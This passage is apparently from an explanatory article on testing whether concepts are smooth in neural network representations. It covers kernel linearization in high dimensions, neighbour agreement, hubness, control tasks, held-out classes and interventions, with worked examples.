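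No input lies between −1 and 1 on the concept axis, which leaves a gap of 2 between the two labels. By the rule about margins, the concept is smooth at all distances below 2. But with 400 examples, a point's nearest example is typically 42 units away and its furthest about 47. Bengio and colleagues note that the ratio between these two distances tends to 1 as the dimension grows, so the nearest neighbour is hardly more informative than any other example. At every distance large enough for a point to have neighbours, about half of them have the wrong label.

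The same arithmetic applies to a network that stores many properties along separate directions, and the survey by Lee and colleagues suggests that language models do this. The average squared distance between two random inputs is twice the total variance, and each independent direction contributes in proportion to its variance. If a layer stored 1,000 independent properties with equal strength in perpendicular directions, each would account for a thousandth of the average squared distance. All the properties could then be perfectly linear without any being smooth at a useful scale.

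This problem can occur without a few dominant coordinates like those in GPT-2. Here every nuisance coordinate is as small as the concept coordinate, so standardizing them changes nothing.

### When do the concept's directions stand out?

Real representations seldom vary equally in all directions. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case in which the labels depend on a few directions and the data also vary most along those directions. The difficulty then depends on an effective dimension, roughly the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction.

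In the example with 1,000 nuisance coordinates, every direction has a variance of 1, so the effective dimension is about 1,000. If the concept took the values ±5, its variance would be 25 and the effective dimension would be about 40. The nearest of the 400 examples would then have the right label about 99% of the time. A concept therefore needs a clearly larger variance than any single nuisance direction, but it does not need to account for most of the distance between examples.

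Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing. On the original images, kernel methods were about as accurate as a two-layer neural network. Adding noise to the fine detail of both the training and test images spread the variance more evenly over all directions. The kernel methods then lost accuracy quickly, while the network lost much less, presumably because it could learn which directions to ignore.

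A trained network may already have shrunk the nuisance directions before a user fits a concept classifier. For labels that depend on a single coordinate, Paccolat and colleagues estimated that in high dimensions, mildly shrinking all the other coordinates by a factor λ divides the error by about λ^(2/3), so halving them cuts the error by over a third. But if the user's concept is also irrelevant to the network's task, training may shrink it too, as happens within a collapsed class.

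The user can also select coordinates. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, tried this on 372 house sale records with 107 features. The error of a kernel method fell and then rose as they added features in order of usefulness. However, such a selection can itself create the smoothness, as can any other metric chosen using the concept labels.

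### Nearly equal distances make the kernel linear

In the example with 1,000 nuisance coordinates, an RBF classifier with the default bandwidth does much better than nearest neighbours, which are almost useless. For any centred data set, the default γ is 1 divided by the total variance, and the average squared distance is twice the total variance, so the average exponent in the kernel is −2. In the example, γ is about 1/1,000 and the exponents have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so nearly all the similarities are close to e⁻², or 0.135.

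Over such a narrow range, a straight line approximates the exponential function well. Writing D for the squared distance and expanding around γD = 2 gives

exp(−γD) ≈ e⁻² · (3 − γD).

Now replace D with ‖h‖² + ‖hᵢ‖² − 2h·hᵢ and add up the similarities with the support vector weights. The weights of the positive and negative examples have equal sums, so the terms that involve only h cancel. What remains is

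s(h) ≈ 2γe⁻² · (Σ aᵢyᵢhᵢ)·h + constant.

This is a linear classifier whose direction is the weighted sum of the positive examples minus the weighted sum of the negative ones. The earlier approximation for very small γ required a bandwidth much larger than the distances between examples. Here the distances are about twice the bandwidth, and the classifier is linear only because the distances are all so similar.

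With 200 examples of each kind and the default C = 1, the weights are nearly equal, so the direction is close to the difference between the class means. That difference is 2 on the concept axis. On each nuisance axis it is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and together 1,000 such axes add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2 to a new input's score. A score of ±2 with this much noise has the right sign about 74% of the time. With 2,000 examples of each kind, the same calculation gives 98%.

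An RBF classifier can reach 98% accuracy on a concept that isn't smooth, even when a point's neighbours predict its label at close to chance. It does this by averaging a tiny effect over thousands of examples at all distances, without using locality. A user who saw only the accuracy might wrongly conclude that the concept was smooth.

Shortening the bandwidth does not help. At γ = 0.5, which worked well for the square of striped animals, the nearest example typically has thousands of times the weight of the next. The RBF classifier would then be a nearest-neighbour classifier with 54% accuracy. In practice its accuracy would be lower, because similarities near e⁻⁹⁰⁰ are too small for a computer's standard number format and become zero.

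An almost flat boundary is harmless for a linear concept but not for the kind of concept that motivated RBF classifiers. If we replace the single concept axis with the two coordinates of the striped animals, each ±1, and keep the 1,000 nuisance coordinates, "striped" depends on the product of these two coordinates, which the linear approximation omits. The table gives estimated accuracies with 400 examples. The last two rows assume that the user knows the layout and chooses the best boundary.

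| Classifier | One concept axis | Striped animals |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 54% | 50% |
| RBF with default settings | 74% | 50% |
| Best flat boundary | 100% | 75% |
| Best curved boundary | 100% | 100% |

If the animals' coordinates were ±10 instead of ±1, the same RBF classifier would be almost perfect, although those two coordinates would account for only a sixth of the total variance. The effective dimension would then be 12. For bell-shaped data and the default γ, the standard deviation of the exponents is at most √(8/effective dimension). It cannot exceed 0.09 when the effective dimension is 1,000, but it can reach 0.9 when the effective dimension is 10, which is too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate.

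### What the theorems assume

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved a general version of this result for the matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples. As the numbers of examples and coordinates grow in proportion, this matrix becomes indistinguishable from a much simpler one built only from dot products between examples, terms that depend on their lengths, a constant, and an extra diagonal term.

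The theorem requires the following:

- The kernel depends on the squared distance divided by the number of coordinates, and is smooth near the typical value of that ratio.
- The variance stays bounded in every direction, and the average variance per coordinate settles down to a limit.
- Each representation is a linear mixture of independent random numbers that do not take extreme values too often (they need slightly more than five finite moments).

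*The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (Do and Vu, 2012) later showed that a weaker version of the result, about the overall distribution of the matrix's eigenvalues, holds under a minimal smoothness requirement.

The extra amount on the diagonal is about 0.59 in the example with one concept axis. This additional similarity between each training example and itself lets a flexible classifier fit the training labels even where no linear pattern exists. A new input is not identical to any training example, so it lacks this extra similarity. We should therefore expect a large gap between training and test accuracy in this setting.

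Donhauser and colleagues extended El Karoui's analysis of similarities to predictions for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two representations and their dot product. These rotation-invariant kernels include the Gaussian. The researchers assumed a bounded target function and data from a mixture model like El Karoui's. They also assumed that the effective dimension grows as n^β, where n is the number of examples, and that the bandwidth grows to match the typical distance. Under these assumptions, the average fitted function approaches a polynomial of degree at most 2⌊2/β⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the representations all have the same length, the maximum degree is ⌊2/β⌋.

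Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product, divided by the squared scale of the data, is tiny. The higher powers of this ratio soon become negligible. If we write the kernel as a power series in the dot product, only the first few terms affect the prediction.

In simulations by Donhauser and colleagues, these limits already appeared with about 50 dimensions and 2,000 examples. When they fitted 100 examples of a sine wave along one coordinate, the fitted curve flattened into a straight line as they added irrelevant coordinates. For the Gaussian kernel, the best bandwidth in their tests corresponded to γ close to 1 divided by the number of dimensions, which is about scikit-learn's default for standardized data. They conjecture that no bandwidth avoids the limit, but their proof for very long bandwidths covers rougher kernels and not the Gaussian.

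Crabbé and van der Schaar presented invariance to isometries as an advantage of their method, but Donhauser and colleagues' work shows a drawback. A kernel whose values stay the same when the data is rotated has to treat all directions alike, so it cannot give more weight to the few that matter for the concept.

### How far do the limits reach?

*Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (Hu and Lu, 2022) makes these limits more precise. In d dimensions, kernel ridge regression learns only polynomials of degree below k when it has far more than d^(k−1) but far fewer than d^k examples. Learning the product of two coordinates, as "striped" requires, therefore takes on the order of d² examples, or a million for 1,000 evenly spread dimensions. Hu and Lu also found that test error can rise near these thresholds before it falls again, so accuracy may drop for a while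 as a user adds examples.

When n and d are proportional, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states that the method learns at most a linear approximation to the target. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) reports that the predictions converge to those of a linear model. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews this work and explains that the key step is splitting the similarity matrix into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. El Karoui's approximation is the simplest such split, and it puts the linear terms in one part and the extra diagonal in the other.

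All these prediction results concern regression, which fits numerical targets by squared error. A support vector classifier can have an easier task because it only has to get the sign right. Paccolat and colleagues studied labels that depend on one coordinate, with data spread continuously across the border. With a short bandwidth, a support vector classifier behaves like nearest neighbours, and its error falls roughly as n^(−1/d). In 100 dimensions, ten times as many examples would reduce the error by about 2%. With a long bandwidth, the error falls at a rate approaching n^(−1/3) in high dimensions, so ten times as many examples would reduce it by more than half.

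These rates come from approximate scaling arguments, and simulations confirmed them. The long-bandwidth calculation excludes the Gaussian kernel. The result also holds for a spherical border, but the border must become more regular as the dimension rises, because the classifier cannot follow bends shorter than the distance between neighbouring support vectors. For regression, however, the same researchers found that the rate depended on the full dimension, even when only one coordinate mattered.

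How much of this applies to a real layer depends mainly on whether its representations form clusters. El Karoui warned that data from the standard models lie close to a sphere and are almost perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real data. When a network's representations have partly collapsed into class clusters, the distances between them vary, so an RBF classifier can use locality to tell the clusters apart.

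Within a single cluster, though, the distances between points may again be nearly equal. An RBF classifier can therefore be local between clusters but almost linear inside each one. It can then learn "striped" if the concept separates tigers from lions, but it may be able to learn a concept that distinguishes some tigers from others only if that concept lies along a direction in the representation space.

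## How can the assumption be tested for a given concept and layer?

An RBF classifier can score well on new inputs because the concept is smooth, because an almost flat boundary is enough, or because the classifier just recognises classes, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the concept is smooth. To distinguish these cases, a user can measure how well neighbours' labels agree, compare several kinds of classifier, and then vary the concept, the classes and the negative examples. These tests should use inputs that the network did not see in training and a distance that the user chose before looking at the labels.

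### Neighbour agreement and graph energy

The most direct test needs no trained classifier. It calculates, for each representation, the fraction of its k nearest neighbours among the other examples that have the same label. The average of these fractions is the neighbour agreement.

Suppose the representations of six photographs are single numbers, and k = 2.

| Photograph | Position | Striped? | Two nearest | Share with the same label |
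|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | yes | B, C | 100% |
| B | 1 | yes | A, C | 100% |
| C | 2.2 | yes | B, D | 50% |
| D | 4 | no | E, C | 50% |
| E | 5 | no | D, F | 100% |
| F | 6.2 | no | E, D | 100% |

The agreement is 10 out of 12, or 83%. To judge this figure, we can shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation. Across all 20 ways to label three of the six photographs as striped, the average agreement is 40%. This average is below 50% because each photograph has only two others with its own label and three with the opposite one. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the average is 49.9%.

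Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, used a related measure to follow class labels through the layers of a network. Link two examples if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and code the labels as s = 1 and s = 0. The graph Laplacian energy is

E = Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between examples i and j, and the sum counts each link once. (The 2018 paper sums over ordered pairs, which doubles the total.) A link between examples with the same label adds nothing. As *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out, the energy is therefore the total similarity across links that join different labels.

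The six photographs have seven links: three among the striped ones, three among the unstriped ones, and one between C and D. If every link has weight 1, the energy is 1, while shuffled labels average 4.2. Only two of the 20 possible labellings have an energy of 1, the real one and the one that swaps striped and unstriped. The rest have 4 or 5. Shuffled labels would therefore have an energy as low as the real one 10% of the time, so six photographs are too few for a convincing test.

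Lassance and colleagues weight each link by similarity. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 0.5, the energy is 0.20 for the real labels and averages 1.54 for shuffled labels. The energy is informative only relative to the shuffled average, because a shorter bandwidth (a larger γ) shrinks every weight. At γ = 5, even shuffled labels average only 0.009.

The energy is also connected to the requirement that the border avoid dense regions. In matrix form it is sᵀLs, where the Laplacian L has each example's total link weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Lassance and colleagues cite an analysis of the related quantity

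(sᵀLᵐs / sᵀs)^(1/m).

For large m, this estimates how rapidly the labels vary over the graph. As the number of labelled points grows, that rate approaches the highest density of data in the region where the classes overlap. A low value therefore suggests that the boundary between the classes passes through a region with little data. Some researchers call the energy Dirichlet energy. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) computes it with representations in place of labels, so it is low when neighbouring nodes of a graph have representations that are close together.

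Computing the agreement for several values of k, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50, and reporting the typical distance to the k-th neighbour for each helps show the scale over which the concept is smooth. If agreement is high for small k and falls as k grows, the distance at which it falls is roughly the longest sensible bandwidth for the concept. If agreement stays close to the shuffled average for every k, the concept is not smooth under that distance measure, though a linear classifier may still find it. With 400 examples and k = 1, the shuffled agreement varies by about three percentage points, so the 54% agreement in the example with 1,000 nuisance coordinates would be hard to tell from chance.

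### When a few points are everyone's neighbour

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points can be among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) called this hubness in *Hubs in Space*. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that it arises when all distances are nearly equal, because a point slightly closer to the centre of the data than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points without really being close to any of them.

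Counting how many neighbour lists each point appears in can reveal hubs. The average count is always k, and a strongly lopsided distribution indicates hubness. Nielsen and colleagues used k = 10 and called a point a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists. With 400 examples, the lists have 4,000 places in total, so ten such hubs would fill at least a quarter of them. A striped hub raises the agreement of striped points and lowers that of unstriped ones, so agreement needs to be reported separately for each label.

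Researchers disagree about whether to correct for hubs. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs when comparing language-model representations by Euclidean distance, and recommend making such comparisons only with a correction. Tětková and colleagues found mostly mild hubness in their networks and did not correct the distances, because a correction might introduce a bias. *GICDM* (2026) reports that in one set of generated bedroom images, the worst hub appeared in 64 neighbourhoods of real images before correction and 4 after. The method stretches crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones until the density is even. This is awkward for a test of concept smoothness, because the assumption depends on which regions are dense, and the RBF classifier will use the uncorrected distances anyway. It seems better to report the uncorrected agreement first and then check whether it holds without the hubs.

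### Comparing three classifiers

The next step is to fit a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and an RBF classifier to the same training examples. The number of neighbours, the linear classifier's penalty, and the RBF classifier's γ and C should be chosen on a validation set, with γ and C tuned jointly. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of test accuracy.

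| Linear | Nearest neighbour | RBF | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | The concept is smooth and close to linear, so the linear classifier is enough. |
| good | poor | good | The concept lies along a direction, and the RBF classifier has become almost linear. This is not evidence of smoothness. |
| good | poor | poor | The concept lies along a direction, and the search over γ and C was too narrow to find the almost linear solution. |
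| poor | good | good | The concept is smooth, with a curved border or several pieces, like "striped". |
| poor | poor | good | The border is curved, but the pattern appears only when the classifier averages over many examples. The concept is smooth at long distances at most. |
| poor | poor | poor | The layer lacks the concept, or the concept has more pieces than the examples cover. |

Small differences between classifiers are often noise. Suppose that out of 100 test images, only the RBF classifier is right on 8 and only the linear classifier is right on 3. The RBF classifier is then five percentage points more accurate, but 11 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven 23% of the time.

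One can check whether an RBF boundary is almost flat by fitting a linear function to the classifier's output and measuring how much of the output's variation it explains on held-out inputs. The fit requires more inputs than the layer has coordinates, but they don't need concept labels because the linear function is fitted to the classifier's output.

A high share of support vectors among the training examples is a warning sign. The other examples have zero weight, so removing one would not change the solution. If we leave out each example in turn and retrain with the same settings, only the support vectors can be misclassified when left out. Leave-one-out accuracy is therefore at least 80% with 80 support vectors among 400 examples, but this lower bound falls to 5% with 380.

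A share near 100% occurs when a very short bandwidth makes the classifier memorize its examples, but also when an almost linear classifier averages over all of them, so it does not prove that the classifier is bad. With a smooth concept, one would hope that the classifier finds a few well-populated regions that a handful of examples can describe, and it has not done so in either case.

### Control concepts

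A concept that passes these tests may still be smooth only because the network groups inputs by class. Control concepts can reveal this. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

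| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large MLP can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

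For concept classifiers, classes take the place of words. "Loop" covers five of the ten digits, and there are 125 other ways to split the digits into two groups of five. A user can draw some of these at random, collect 200 examples from each side, and fit the same classifier with the same search over settings. If the random groups score as well as "loop", the result shows only that the layer has a cluster for each digit. If "loop" scores better, digits with a loop are closer together than arbitrary digits, although something else they share could be the reason.

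A second control shuffles the real labels within each class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both controls to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

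This second control is impossible with the digits because all the 2s have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. The user would first have to label individual images by whether the writer drew a loop.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) criticizes control tasks, arguing that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. If the aim is to estimate how much information a representation carries about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and there is no reason to penalize memorization. The paper also shows that if every sentence gets a distinct representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Its prompting-based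 probe scored 74% on random word tags, about 20 points below its score on the real tags.

These objections are strong against using selectivity to choose a probe, but weaker here. Random groups of digits are easy to recognise because the layer encodes the digit, which is what the control is meant to reveal. Pimentel and colleagues' argument also implies that almost any layer contains information about the concept, so claiming only that a layer contains the concept is too weak. Smoothness concerns how easily a distance-based method can extract that information. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

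*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the representations, and reports that this avoids the tuning that selectivity needs. A similar but simpler approach is to plot accuracy against the number of training examples. If "loop" reaches 90% with 30 examples and random groups need 150, the layer makes "loop" easier to learn than the random groups, even if both reach the same accuracy with 400.

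### Holding out a whole class

A stricter test is to train the classifier on some classes and test it on others. For example, a classifier that learns "striped" from tigers and lions can be tested on whether it recognises the stripes of zebras.

In the square of striped animals, a classifier trained on the tiger at (1, 1) and the lion at (−1, 1) gets both of the other animals wrong. It learns that positions on the right are striped, so it classifies the zebra at (−1, −1) as unstriped and the cow at (1, −1) as striped. An RBF classifier makes the same mistakes, because the zebra is closer to the lion and the cow is closer to the tiger. Failing this test is not evidence against smoothness. "Striped" is perfectly smooth in this space, but smoothness guarantees nothing about a cluster with no labelled examples. The test shows whether the network represents stripes in a way that different animals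 share.

Neuroscientists call the result cross-condition generalization performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder trained to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then tested on blue ones. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), an abstraction score largely determines how well a linear probe transfers, under mild assumptions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors, one for each colour, where each vector is the mean representation of one shape minus that of the other. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. In the square, tiger minus lion is (2, 0) and zebra minus cow is (−2, 0), so the score is −1.

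With more classes, one can divide the bird species into five groups and hold out each group in turn. Close relatives should be in the same group, or the classifier may recognize a held-out gull because it was trained on another gull. The training set should also contain many different species. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained nonlinear probes on some combinations of properties and tested them on unseen combinations. Pretrained vision models did better than a network trained from scratch, but all of them did poorly until the training combinations were diverse.

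The same test works for sources of data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes separated correct from incorrect answers less well on a data set left out of their training, and the separation mostly disappeared when they were trained on a different task. Probes trained on each data set separately still worked, so the information was present but arranged differently across sources. An RBF classifier can work under these conditions only if it has examples from every source.

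If there are too few classes to hold any out, a user can change how often the concept appears with something else, such as a particular setting. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) trains on data where the setting strongly predicts the label, then weakens, removes or reverses that link in the test data while keeping the proportion of each label fixed. For stripes, a user could train on photographs where most striped animals are on grassland and test on photographs where most are not. A drop in accuracy would mean the classifier had partly learned to recognise grass.

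### Changing the negatives and the data set

The choice of negative examples affects the classifier even when there are plenty of them. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show this for the vector that points from the mean of the negatives to the mean of the positives. Its expected value is

μ(positives) − μ(negatives),

and its covariance is the covariance of each set divided by the number of examples in that set, added together. More examples shrink the covariance but leave the expected value alone. If two kinds of negatives have different means, the vectors will differ by that amount however many examples the user collects. The concept density also subtracts an average over the negatives, so the same applies to it.

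The skin-cancer example of Nicolson and colleagues shows how this can mislead. With random images as negatives, linear classifiers for most medical features were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which experts had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then more similar to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept's vector. The two features shared the same negatives, so both vectors probably represented vascular structures of any kind. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful explanation. A test of whether a network distinguishes regular from irregular structures should include examples of one among the negatives for the other.

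The source of the positive examples also matters. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, learned vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors had an average AUC above 85%, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, which is nearly perpendicular. The researchers suspect this is because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data.

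A low cosine somewhat exaggerates the problem, because two classifiers can have very different weights and still agree on most images. An RBF classifier also has no single vector to compare. A better check is to fit one classifier per data set and apply both to the same new images. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 82% of the images. Much less agreement would mean that at least one has learned something specific to its data set.

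Neighbour agreement also needs to be checked with different negatives. If the negatives are random photographs, the nearest neighbours of a striped-animal image may share its label only because they also show animals. A user could repeat the calculation with random negatives, with unstriped animals, and with unstriped animals against similar backgrounds. If agreement is high only with random negatives, the layer may not separate striped animals from unstriped ones.

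### Does the network use the concept?

A concept can pass every test so far without affecting the network's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar compute the TCAR score from the first part of the network, g, and the concept activation region, without using the remaining layers, l. If we replaced l with layers whose output did not depend on stripes, the score for zebras and "striped" would stay the same.

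The TCAV score does involve l, but it can mislead. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. According to the score, red made the network more likely to detect striped triangles. But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it very probably did not use red. The vector for "red" also represented "triangle". In another of their experiments, the vectors for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but the scores for "cross" indicated opposite effects at two consecutive layers.

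Showing that the network uses a concept requires an intervention in which the user changes the representation h so that the concept is absent, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes. With a linear classifier, the user can remove the concept by subtracting the component of h along the concept vector.

A curved region has no such vector. One could move h towards lower concept density until it leaves the region, but where it ends up depends on where it starts. The photograph at (0.8, 0.9) would cross the vertical axis towards the lion, while the one at (0.9, 0.8) would cross the horizontal axis towards the cow. Removing the stripes this way would turn two nearly identical tigers into different animals.

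The prediction for the tiger changes to "lion" exactly where the path crosses the border of the striped region. That border is also the border between the classes, so no edit in this space can remove the tiger's stripes without also changing its class. The changed prediction is therefore not strong evidence that the network uses stripes. The intervention is informative only if the concept can vary while the class stays the same.

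Another problem is that paths between separate pieces of a region cross empty space. The later layers never received representations from that space during training, so a change in the output there may have nothing to do with the concept. Moving h directly to another well-populated region, as Shafran and colleagues did with their region centres, avoids the empty space but also changes everything else that differs between the two regions.

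Replacing h with the representation of a photograph whose stripes have been painted over keeps h realistic. However, replacing the whole layer gives the same output as running the edited photograph through the network, so it can show that the network responds to stripes, but not that the response depends on the region the classifier found. Testing this dependence requires changing only the part of h that affects the concept classifier, and comparing the result with equally large changes that leave the classifier's output the same. If both kinds of change affect the prediction equally, there is no evidence that the network uses the region.
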